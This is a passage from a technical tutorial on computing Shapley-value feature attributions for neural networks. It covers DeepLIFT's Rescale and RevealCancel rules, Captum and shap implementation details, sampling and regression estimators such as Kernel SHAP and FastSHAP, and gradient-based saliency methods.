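The RevealCancel rule separates the contributions that push a unit up from those that push it down. Let $\Delta x^+$ be the sum of the positive terms $w_i\,\Delta x_i$ entering a nonlinear unit $y=f(x)$, and $\Delta x^-$ the sum of the negative ones. The rule treats these two sums as players who can arrive in either order:

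$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^-+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0+\Delta x^-)\big],$$

$$\Delta y^-=\tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^-)-f(x^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x^0+\Delta x^++\Delta x^-)-f(x^0+\Delta x^+)\big].$$

These are the Shapley values of the two sums. They add up to $f(x)-f(x^0)$, so the layer preserves the total. The unit has two multipliers, $\Delta y^+/\Delta x^+$ for the inputs that raised it and $\Delta y^-/\Delta x^-$ for those that lowered it.

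In the network for the minimum, $\Delta x^+=3$ comes from $x_1$ and $\Delta x^-=-1$ comes from $x_2$. The formulas give

$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12(3-0)+\tfrac12(2-0)=2.5,\qquad \Delta y^-=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(2-3)=-0.5.$$

Since the network subtracts the ReLU's output, $x_1$ gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0.5, which are the exact values.

A network needs to compute something like a minimum when an output depends on two things both being present. Shrikumar and colleagues tested such a case by inserting binding sites for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, into artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. One of the network's outputs predicted whether a sequence contained both kinds of site. For this output, Rescale assigned a total contribution of zero or less to some strong TAL1 sites in sequences that contained both kinds. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this.

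But using RevealCancel on the convolutional layers as well made the scores noisier. Each convolutional unit in this network detects a short pattern, and a unit that stays off may have received only noise. Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ and receives contributions of +4 and −3 from two features, starting from $x^0=0$. Its output is 0 on both the baseline and the input, so Rescale passes nothing back. RevealCancel passes back +1 and −1, because the positive contribution alone would have switched the unit on.

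With one feature in each group, +1 and −1 are also the exact Shapley values. Rescale's less noisy scores therefore depart from Shapley values within this unit, though a biologist looking for binding sites may prefer them. On handwritten digits, however, Shrikumar and colleagues found that replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made the scores less effective for choosing which pixels to erase.

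### Exact between groups, proportional within them

Chen and colleagues describe Rescale and RevealCancel as versions of one approximation for a nonlinear unit applied to a weighted sum. The approximation divides the sum's inputs into $k$ groups, computes the groups' Shapley values exactly, and splits each group's value among its members in proportion to their terms $w_i\,\Delta x_i$. Rescale puts all the inputs in one group, while RevealCancel separates those with positive terms from those with negative terms.

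Giving every input its own group would make the unit's Shapley values exact, but $k$ groups have $2^k$ coalitions, and a unit in a 3 × 3 convolution over 64 channels has 576 inputs. RevealCancel uses two groups, one for positive and one for negative changes, so it evaluates the nonlinear function only four times, at $x^0$, $x^0+\Delta x^+$, $x^0+\Delta x^-$ and $x$.

RevealCancel gives the same scores as Rescale when all the terms have the same sign, because they then fall in one group. This happens in the earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-1)$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), where both terms are positive. Both rules return 4/3 and 2/3, while the exact values are 1.5 and 0.5, because a proportional split does not account for $x_2$ being unable to switch the unit on by itself.

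The dividing line need not be at zero. Chen and colleagues (2019) also tried RevealCancel-Mean, a variant with a different threshold. They explained the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+100)$ for 100 random inputs between −1,000 and 1,000, with a baseline of zero, and compared the scores with exact Shapley values. The variant had much smaller errors than Rescale and slightly smaller ones than the original RevealCancel. The function has a single ReLU, so the experiment tests the rule only within one unit and does not show how much the variant would help in a deep network.

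### When the result is exact

DeepLIFT-SHAP gives exact interventional Shapley values for linear networks. It also does so for a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, however complicated those functions are, because it assigns each feature the whole change in that feature's function.

A ReLU network also gives an exact result if no ReLU switches on or off across the inputs used in the exact calculation, which are the photograph, the baseline and every splice of the two. The network is then linear over all of them. A ReLU can be on for both the photograph and the baseline but off for a splice. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1+x_1-x_2)$ outputs 1 at both the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 3), and Rescale gives 3 to $x_1$ and −3 to $x_2$. But when only $x_2$ is present, the unit switches off, so $x_2$ lowers the output by only 1 instead of 3. The exact values are therefore 2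 and −2. DeepLIFT doesn't account for this switch because it runs the network only on the input and the baseline.

### How errors build up with depth

Computing every unit exactly would still leave an error, because the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values in general, as Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*. Suppose a network computes the earlier product $x_1x_2x_3$ by multiplying $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. The second multiplication then has two inputs, $x_1x_2$ and $x_3$. The layer-by-layer method treats them as equally likely to come last, so it gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ together half the credit. In a random order of the three features, however, $x_3$ comes last only one time in three, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ should together get two-thirds.

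The error can grow quickly in a longer chain. If a network multiplies ten features one at a time, and each is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, the last feature gets 1/2 and the first two get 1/512 each. The exact values are all 1/10. Depth alone does not cause this error. If a network multiplies eight such features in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs until one product remains, each feature gets the correct 1/8 after three layers, because each goes through the same number of multiplications.

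Hidden units in an image network cause another problem because they can take many values between their baseline and final values as pixels are added. For example, an ear detector may be partly active when half the ear's pixels are present. The multipliers in the layers above depend only on the detector's values at the two endpoints, so they don't account for any threshold it crosses in between.

Averaging over more baselines reduces noise but does not remove these errors. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) therefore classes DeepLIFT as a biased estimator of the Shapley values for a given baseline. The errors for different baselines may partly cancel in the average, but this is not guaranteed.

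### Measured errors

Ancona and colleagues measured how close several methods came to Shapley values on three networks. They used a zero baseline throughout, and compared both the sizes of the scores and the ranking of the features:

| Task | Features | Inputs explained | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 | 100 | Exact, with 262,144 evaluations for each input |
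| Binding sites in DNA | 200 positions | 50 | Sampling, with about 800,000 iterations for each input |
| Handwritten digits | 784 pixels | 50 | Sampling, with about 6 million evaluations |

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) passes an average and a variance through the network for random coalitions of each size. In its designers' tests, DASP came closer to the reference values on all three tasks than DeepLIFT with either rule, integrated gradients or hiding one feature at a time, but it needed many more evaluations than DeepLIFT. On the digits, DASP was much more accurate than the fast methods, whose maps also tended to look noisier.

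Of the fast methods, DeepLIFT with Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer came closest to Shapley values on the DNA task. Shrikumar and colleagues had already preferred this combination because its maps were less noisy. Its closeness to Shapley values is reassuring because Rescale can ignore real marginal contributions within a single unit.

The study is good evidence that DeepLIFT's error is large enough to matter even in small networks. It is weaker evidence about current use, because it included no large photograph classifiers and no explanations averaged over a set of baselines. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* also reports that DASP has the lower bias, but cites this same study for it. Anyone who needs the size of the error for a particular network is therefore better off measuring it on a few images, using a sampling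 method and the same baselines.

### Max pooling, products and minimums

A max-pooling layer returns the largest of several activations, so the rule for single-input units does not apply. Shrikumar and colleagues did not settle how best to handle max pooling, and used strided convolutions instead of pooling layers in their digit classifier. Lundberg and Lee proposed using the exact Shapley values of the maximum function.

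Captum uses a simpler rule. The whole change in the maximum is assigned to the unit with the largest value on the input if the maximum rises, or to the unit with the largest value on the baseline if it falls. This keeps the total correct, but in the three-player quiz game it would give A all 5 dollars instead of 3 to A and 2 to B. In an image, two neighbouring detectors that respond almost equally strongly can therefore get very different scores.

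A product of two varying quantities has an exact and inexpensive rule, which comes from averaging over the two orders of arrival:

$$C_{x_1}=\tfrac12\,\Delta x_1\,(x_2+x_2^0),\qquad C_{x_2}=\tfrac12\,\Delta x_2\,(x_1+x_1^0).$$

Captum applies this split to products and a similar one to quotients, and according to a comment in its source code, the shap library does the same. Captum also computes the two-player Shapley values when a network calls PyTorch's function for the minimum of two tensors. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), each feature then gets 0.5. If the programmer instead writes the minimum as $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. The two networks give the same output for every input, so the attributions differ only because the code is written differently.

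### Attention

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, contain several of these operations. Each layer multiplies vectors called queries and keys to get a score for each pair of positions, applies a softmax to turn the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, called values. Captum extends the rule for products to matrix multiplication. To compute one factor's contribution, it replaces the other factor with its average over the input and the baseline.

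Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the number it multiplies rises from 2 to 4. Their product rises from 0.2 to 3.6. The weight gets 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 of the increase, and the number gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attribution counts changes in both the weights and the content, whereas a plot of the attention weights shows only the weights.

Softmax is harder because each weight depends on every score. When a network calls softmax as a function, Captum breaks it into steps. It subtracts the largest score from every score to avoid very large numbers, then handles the exponentials, their sum and the division with the usual rules. The subtraction causes the problem, because Captum applies the Rescale rule to each score as if the result depended on that score alone.

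For example, suppose two scores are (0, 0) on the baseline and (5, 0.01) on the input. The first weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.993, almost entirely because of the first score. After the subtraction, the scores are (0, 0) on the baseline and (0, −4.99) on the input, so the first appears not to have changed. As the code stands, it assigns the entire increase to the second score and nothing to the first. The total is still correct, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake. If the second score had stayed at exactly 0, the code would assign zero to both scores and the check would fail.

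Captum has no special rule for PyTorch's fused attention function, which performs the whole attention calculation in one call. The backward pass through it therefore uses ordinary derivatives, and the totals will generally be wrong. Someone explaining a vision transformer should check which attention code the model runs and compare at least a few region scores with those from a method that uses only the model's outputs.

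### Normalisation layers and reused units

Batch normalisation shifts and scales each channel. In evaluation mode, the shift and scale are constants, so the layer is linear and the Linear rule is exact.

Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, calculates the mean and spread from the current input. The layer is nonlinear because its scale depends on the same activations that it multiplies. As of June 2026, Captum's source code has no rule for PyTorch's built-in version, so ordinary derivatives pass through it and local accuracy can fail. Captum does have rules for squares, products and reciprocal square roots, so a version written out in those operations can preserve local accuracy. Dividing by an ordinary square root, which has no rule, would break it again.

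Captum also raises an error when a network uses the same activation module twice. It stores each module's input and output on the module and deletes them after the backward pass uses them, so they are gone when the backward pass reaches the module's earlier use. This often happens with residual networks, whose blocks may pass the outputs of several layers through one ReLU object. Creating a separate ReLU for each use fixes the error without changing the network's function or requiring retraining.

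Captum cannot access the sigmoid and tanh units inside built-in recurrent layers such as PyTorch's LSTM, so its documentation suggests rebuilding these layers from accessible parts.

### How the software compares

These programs use PyTorch's automatic differentiation. They run the input and the baseline through the network together. The backward pass then applies the chain rule as usual, except that $\Delta y/\Delta x$ replaces the local derivative at each nonlinear unit.

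| Program | Rule for single-input units | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, *DeepLiftShap* | Rescale | At least two, supplied by the user |
| shap, *DeepExplainer* | Rescale | Background samples supplied by the user |
| tangermeme, *deep_lift_shap* | Rescale | 20 shuffled copies of each DNA sequence by default |

SHAP's documentation describes DeepExplainer as an enhanced version of DeepLIFT whose rules approximate Shapley values at each node. When a unit has one input, that input's exact Shapley value is the whole change in the unit's output, which is what the Rescale rule assigns. The enhancements are therefore in how DeepExplainer handles operations with several inputs, such as products, and in its averaging over baselines.

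None of the three offers RevealCancel as a standard option, and Captum's documentation still lists it as planned. Shrikumar and colleagues' own software is the obvious place to look for it, but it supports fewer kinds of network. The DeepLIFT FAQ refers users with unsupported architectures to shap, Captum or another package, DeepExplain.

Programs that use the same rules and baselines should produce the same scores. tangermeme's developers compared its function with Captum's on the read-count output of a BPNet model, using the same 20 shuffled sequences, and the attributions were identical. The two programs differ more in how a user adds support for an unfamiliar nonlinear layer. tangermeme accepts a list of extra layers as an argument, but the only way its developers found to add one to Captum was to edit a dictionary inside the library.

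When a layer is registered this way, the standard function requires its input and output to have the same size, and it treats each output value as a function of only the input value in the same position. In BPNet's profile calculation, however, each registered value is a logit multiplied by its softmax probability, which depends on all the other logits as well. Registration restores the correct total, but it assigns the whole change at each position to that position's own logit. The attributions can therefore sum to nearly the correct total and still approximate the Shapley values poorly.

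tangermeme also adjusts its scores for DNA. The network receives four numbers for each position, one for each letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest. If a position has G in the sequence and A in the baseline, the number for G rises from 0 to 1 and the number for A falls from 1 to 0. With multipliers of 0.3 for G and −0.1 for A, the two contributions are 0.3 and 0.1. tangermeme combines them into a score of 0.4 for the G, since a position cannot gain one letter without losing another. Captum returns the separate numbers unless the user supplies a function to combine them.

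### What each run costs

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) describes Deep SHAP as requiring one extra backward pass after the forward pass. This count applies to a single baseline. Explaining $n$ images against $K$ baselines requires $nK$ image-baseline pairs, and both members of each pair go through a forward and a backward pass. With 50 baselines, one image therefore requires the equivalent of 100 forward and 100 backward passes, which a graphics processor can run in parallel.

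Memory is often a tighter limit than time. Captum puts all the pairs in a single batch, so ten photographs and 100 baselines make 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 images. At 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values of four bytes each, the images alone take up about 1.2 gigabytes, and the stored activations of a deep network can take up many times more.

The remedy is to run a few baselines at a time and average the results, weighting each batch by its number of baselines. Apart from rounding, the scores are the same as when all the baselines are run at once. tangermeme does this automatically. Its batch size is the number of sequence-baseline pairs, 32 by default, so one sequence's baselines can be spread over several batches.

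Methods that sample coalitions take much longer than DeepSHAP to produce comparable results. When Chen and colleagues explained a digit classifier that combined a convolutional network with decision trees, DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than the quickest general-purpose method. When they explained the loss of their mortality model, it was about a hundred times faster. In both cases, its scores did about as well as the best alternatives in tests that removed features and measured the change in the output. These tests measure how well the scores rank features, so a method can do well even when its individual scores differ from the exact Shapley values.

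## When to use another Shapley estimator

DeepLIFT-SHAP uses the network's internals, which makes it fast but prevents it from explaining a model available only through an online service. It is also a poor choice for networks with layers its rules do not fit, such as fused attention or layer normalisation. Even when every rule applies, DeepLIFT-SHAP has an error of unknown size that extra computation does not remove, so anyone who has to state how accurate the scores are needs another method.

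The main alternatives need only the network's outputs. Permutation sampling averages marginal contributions over random orders, Kernel SHAP fits a weighted regression to the outputs on random coalitions, and FastSHAP trains a second network to predict the scores. For a photograph divided into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, which gives 196 players, they compare as follows:

| Method | Network runs for one photograph | Sources of error | Exact total? |
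|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT-SHAP, 100 baselines | 200 forward, 200 backward | Layer-by-layer approximation | Yes, if every layer has a suitable rule |
| Permutation sampling, 1,000 orders, one baseline | 195,002 forward | Random choice of orders | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP, 100 runs per patch, one baseline | 19,600 forward | Random choice of coalitions | Yes |
| FastSHAP, after training | 2 forward, plus one run of the second network | Imperfect training, unfamiliar images | Yes, after a correction |

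### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko used in 2010, adds the photograph's patches to the baseline image one at a time in a random order and records each change in the output. The changes in each order add up to the difference between the outputs on the photograph and the baseline, so local accuracy holds exactly after a single order, even though the individual scores may still be very inaccurate.

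Adding 196 patches in one order produces 195 partly filled images. A thousand orders take 195,000 forward runs, plus one each for the baseline and the whole photograph. 100 DeepLIFT passes take 200 forward and 200 backward runs, equivalent to 600 forward runs if a backward run takes about twice as long as a forward run. Sampling then takes about 325 times as long as DeepLIFT. On a machine that processes 1,000 images per second, DeepLIFT would take 0.6 seconds and sampling more than three minutes.

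The comparison used 100 baselines for DeepLIFT and one for sampling. This puts DeepLIFT at little disadvantage, because sampling can use all 100 with almost no extra computation. If ten of the orders start from each baseline, sampling takes 195,101 runs and estimates the interventional Shapley values for the whole set.

The only error is random, and the user can estimate it the same way as the error from using a limited number of baselines. If a patch's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.5 logit points, the standard error after 1,000 independent orders is about 0.016. That is about a third of the average score, which is 0.05 if the patches share 10 logit points. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 10,000 orders, or almost two million runs.

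A standard error gives an approximate margin. A guaranteed one requires limits on the marginal contributions, which a logit may not have but a probability does, since adding a patch can change it by at most 1 in either direction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then gives the number of orders $m$ needed for an error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

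$$m\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Bounding one patch's error below 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 orders, or more than 14 million runs. The bound requires this many because it allows for the worst possible spread of marginal contributions. Most users will have to settle for the standard error.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP in 2017. It treats the scores as the coefficients of the on/off model $g$ from the discussion of axioms, and chooses them so that $g$ matches the network's outputs on different coalitions as closely as possible. With $v(\emptyset)=0$, the scores minimise

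$$\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The weight $\pi(S)$, called the Shapley kernel, is infinite for the empty and full coalitions because its denominator is zero. Any mismatch on either coalition would make the sum infinite, so the best fit has to reproduce both outputs exactly. Matching the empty coalition sets $\phi_0$ to the output on the baseline. Matching the full coalition makes the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, which is local accuracy. In practice, a program imposes these two conditions as equations and fits the scores only to the remaining coalitions.

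The prize game shows that the regression gives the right answer. With three players, the other six coalitions all have a weight of 1/3, so we can ignore the weights. If the shares are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the sum to minimise is

$$(a-5)^2+(b-4)^2+c^2+(a+b-5)^2+(a+c-5)^2+(b+c-4)^2.$$

Since the shares must add up to 5, this simplifies to

$$(a-5)^2+(a-1)^2+(b-4)^2+b^2+2c^2.$$

The minimum is at $a=3$, $b=2$ and $c=0$, which are the Shapley values. In every game, the minimum is at the Shapley values when the regression includes all the coalitions.

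Kernel SHAP saves time by using a random sample of coalitions. Each run of the network helps estimate all the scores at once, but the sample has to be large compared with the number of players. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on a network that predicts how a fluid flows. With 64 players and 1,024 runs, Kernel SHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.999 with reference values from a much longer calculation. With 1,024 players and 2,048 runs, the correlation was 0.05, so the scores were useless. Their total would still have been correct, because the program enforces it. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 runs per image, or about 64 per pixel.

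Repeating the calculation with new random coalitions shows how much the scores vary. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) estimates this variance without repeating the calculation. It never draws the same coalition twice, so it can use variance estimation methods for samples from a finite population.

### Getting more from each run

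The simplest improvement is to evaluate every sampled coalition together with its complement, the set of players it leaves out. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that this paired sampling cut their method's squared error by a factor of about four or more. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why it works. Any game is the sum of an even part, which gives a coalition and its complement the same value, and an odd part, which gives them opposite values. The even part has no effect on the Shapley values.

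To see why, suppose player $i$ joins the coalition $P$ in some order and adds $v(P\cup\{i\})-v(P)$. In the reverse order, $i$ joins the complement of $P\cup\{i\}$ to form the complement of $P$. If the game is even, $i$ then adds $v(P)-v(P\cup\{i\})$, which cancels the first contribution. The earlier game in which any one or two players earn 10 and all three earn nothing is even, so its Shapley values are zero. Paired sampling removes the even part of a game from the regression, so that part no longer adds noise to the scores.

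Musco and Witter also changed how often coalitions of each size appear in the sample. With 196 patches, Kernel SHAP is about 49 times as likely to draw a coalition of one patch as one of 98. Their method, Leverage SHAP, draws all sizes equally often and adjusts the weights to compensate. On tree-based models with known Shapley values, its error was about half that of the shap library's optimised Kernel SHAP. They prove that a number of runs proportional to $n\log n$ is enough for a nearly optimal regression. The resulting bound on the scores' error depends on how far the game is from a sum of separate contributions, which the user does not usually know.

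Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine regression with sampling. They fit a simpler model $h$, such as a set of decision trees, to the outputs on the sampled coalitions. Linearity gives

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(h)+\phi_i(v-h).$$

The first term is easy to calculate exactly for trees, and sampling estimates the second. If $h$ fits well, the second term is small and so is its sampling error. The estimates add up to the exact total if the program evaluates the empty and full coalitions and counts them in full, because every other coalition cancels out of the sum. Across eight data sets, the average error was up to 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP, 6.5 times lower than with Kernel SHAP and 11 times lower than with permutation sampling. With few runs, however, the trees fit badly and Kernel SHAP does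 better.

Another approach keeps Kernel SHAP's regression but adds terms for combinations of players. *PolySHAP* (2026) reports more accurate scores than Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP reduces this number by fitting only the odd part of the game and using decision trees to select the most important combinations. Its regression enforces the correct total, but with fewer than about ten runs per player, OddSHAP instead returns the trees' own Shapley values, whose sum may be slightly wrong.

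They compared the estimators using about 100 runs per player. The table shows how many times lower each method's mean squared error was than that of permutation sampling:

| Model explained | Players | Leverage SHAP | Regression-adjusted sampling | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 16 patches | 3.4 | 12 | 9 |
| Language model | 14 words | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| Decision trees, crime data | 101 features | 3.6 | 5 | 21 |

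These are large gains. The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so reducing it by a factor of 12 saves more than nine-tenths of the runs. But the two neural networks had at most 16 players, because the researchers needed exact values for comparison and 16 players have only 65,536 coalitions. Whether the gains are as large for 196 patches is unknown.

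Results on decision trees may not carry over to neural networks. One method in the comparison assumes that combinations of five or more players have no effect of their own. It was among the most accurate on several tree-based models, but on the vision transformer its error was more than four times that of permutation sampling.

The newest estimators also choose which coalitions to evaluate. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) models the game with a Gaussian process, which predicts the value of each untested coalition and how uncertain that prediction is. The method then evaluates the pair of complementary coalitions expected to reveal most about the Shapley values. It had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 runs, and sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with only about half as many runs.

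ShapleyOG takes about a minute to choose the coalitions for 2,048 model runs, and around a quarter of an hour for 8,192 runs on the larger problems. In tests, it was worth using once a single run took a tenth of a second. An ordinary image classifier can process many images in that time, so OddSHAP or regression-adjusted sampling is usually a better choice for it. A large model that takes a second per run is a much better candidate for ShapleyOG.

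### Exact values and guaranteed bounds

Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks in general is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites several proofs. No method can therefore compute exact values in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. Musco and Witter note that even approximating the values to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard for general games. A very small score may be the sum of large contributions that almost cancel, so estimating it to within 10% requires extreme precision. The sampling bounds above avoid this difficulty because they limit the absolute error.

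These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. Boetius and colleagues use this to calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits for each score. Their method, VeriSHAP, divides coalitions into groups, such as all those with patch 1 but not patch 2. It then propagates ranges of possible values through the network's layers to find limits on what patch 3 could add to any coalition in the group.

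Suppose the limits are 0.1 and 0.3. A random order puts patch 1 before patch 3 and patch 2 after it one time in six, so this group contributes between 0.017 and 0.05 to the score of patch 3. Adding up the limits on each group's contribution gives limits on the score, and splitting the groups further narrows these limits until they meet at the exact value.

For a handwritten digit divided into an 8 × 8 grid, VeriSHAP found the exact values in 34 seconds, although 64 players have more than $10^{19}$ coalitions. It could process many coalitions as a group because the network's output was the same for all of them. On tabular data with 60 features, it found limits within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but did not reach exact values within ten minutes. It failed to find tight limits on three other data sets with fewer features. The method suits small networks when the scores must be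 guaranteed, but it requires access to the network's internals and a way to propagate ranges through every layer.

Exact values also let researchers test estimators on networks with more players than before. Boetius and colleagues confirmed that Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP. The tree-based version of regression-adjusted sampling did well on some data sets and badly on others, so its good results on small transformers may not hold for other networks.

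### Learned explainers

All of these methods start again with each new photograph. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train a second network, the explainer, which takes an image $x$ and a class $c$ and returns all the scores in one run. Its training needs no examples of correct Shapley values. At each step, the program draws an image, a class and a coalition, and adjusts the explainer's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

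$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c,S}\Big[\Big(v_{x,c}(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,c;\theta)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The coalitions are drawn from the Shapley kernel, so this is Kernel SHAP's regression fitted to all images at once. With enough data and a flexible enough explainer, the scores that minimise the regression loss and sum to the correct total are the exact Shapley values.

To restore the total, the program divides any shortfall equally among the players:

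$$\phi_i\;\leftarrow\;\phi_i+\frac1n\Big(v(N)-\sum_j\phi_j\Big).$$

If the scores of 196 patches should add up to 10 logit points but the explainer's scores add up to 8.04, each patch gets another 0.01. Jethani and colleagues prove that this never moves the scores as a whole further from the Shapley values. But it can make individual scores worse, for example by changing a correct score of zero to 0.01.

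By default, explainer networks are trained using a second network that estimates the original model's output when part of the input is missing. This gives conditional Shapley values, whereas DeepLIFT-SHAP approximates interventional ones. The scores also add up to a difference between the second network's outputs, which may not exactly match the original model's. Users who want interventional values can train the explainer on those instead.

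On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Jethani and colleagues also used FastSHAP on photographs. *Learning to estimate Shapley values with vision transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2023) extended it to vision transformers and also used one as the explainer. A transformer suits this role because it already represents an image as patches and can return a score for each.

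Training an explainer takes a lot of computation. For the physics models that Stiller and colleagues studied, it reduced total computation only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem and the method it replaced. A company that attaches an explanation to every prediction may reach that number quickly, but a researcher examining a few hundred photographs will not. Retraining the original model also makes the explainer outdated. Because the explainer does not measure how accurate a particular explanation is, users should check a sample of its scores with permutation sampling, especially for images unlike those in training.

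### Explaining vision-language models

Sampling methods work on vision-language models without special rules for their layers, and the players can be whole words or video frames. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, used the shap library's sampling to study six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The payout was the logit of an answer's letter. They removed a frame by turning it black and a word by replacing it with a blank space. Some models received up to 180 frames, and the calculation took so long that the study used only 50 or 60 questions from each of its four data sets.

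For five of the six models, the video as a whole contributed less than an equal share of the summed absolute scores. Individual frames contributed much less than individual words, particularly in the models that received many frames. Adding more wrong answer options increased the video's contribution.

Pollard and Wray conclude that the models underuse video. The totals support this better than the scores of single frames do, because neighbouring frames are often nearly identical. If a model needs only one of 180 identical frames, each gets a score of 1/180 even though the video is essential. The totals can still be too low because, as with duplicate pixels, the frames' scores can add up to less than the video would get as a single player. They can also be too high, because random error gives irrelevant frames small nonzero scores, and the absolute values of 180 such scores can add up to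 a substantial contribution.

To compare video with text, it would be better to treat the video, the question and the answers as three players. Three players form only eight coalitions, so eight runs per question would give exact Shapley values and leave time for thousands of questions. The results would still depend on how the model responds to an all-black video or a blank question.

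## Where Shapley-style and gradient-style explanations disagree

Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP estimate the same Shapley values, so if they disagree about a photograph, at least one estimate is inaccurate. Gradient-style methods use the network's derivatives to calculate a different quantity, so their maps can differ from a Shapley map even when both are accurate. A user comparing the maps therefore has to know what each method measures.

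### Scores built from derivatives

The simplest gradient-style score for a pixel is the derivative of the logit with respect to the pixel's value, $\partial f/\partial x_i$. One forward and one backward pass compute it for every pixel. Many saliency maps show only its absolute value, which is how *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) defines the plain gradient method. These maps don't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit.

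Raw gradients are often noisy, because a function can have steep ripples that barely affect its output. For example, $x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, yet its derivative swings between −9 and 11. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over $n$ copies of the image, each with different random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon_k).$$

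With many copies, this approaches the gradient of a blurred version of $f$, whose output at each point is the average of $f$ over noisy copies of that point.

Gradient×input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value, which Shrikumar and colleagues describe as implicitly using a baseline of zero. The method was originally meant to make attribution maps sharper. But in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the input image itself, since the method multiplies the gradients by the image.

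Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the straight line from a baseline $b$ to the image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, so the method has local accuracy. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over points on the line, so the total is only as accurate as that average. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) reports that this usually takes about 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

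Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over a baseline distribution. A program can estimate this average by drawing, for each gradient calculation, one random baseline and one random point on the line from it to the image. The attributions have the right total on average, but a single draw loses local accuracy, as Hesse and colleagues note. Software often calls this method Grad-SHAP or gradient SHAP, so a map labelled "SHAP" may show expected gradients. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which explains networks that diagnose malaria from images, uses this method.

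Grad-CAM scores positions in a convolutional layer, usually the last one, instead of pixels. Let $A^k_{pq}$ be the activation of the layer's $k$-th channel at grid position $(p,q)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. The score is

$$s_{pq}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{pq}\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

For a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 produces a 7 × 7 grid, so the Grad-CAM map has only 49 cells. Programs then normalise the map, which leaves its colours without units, and enlarge it to cover the picture. *GRALIS* (2026) notes that Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass but lacks completeness.

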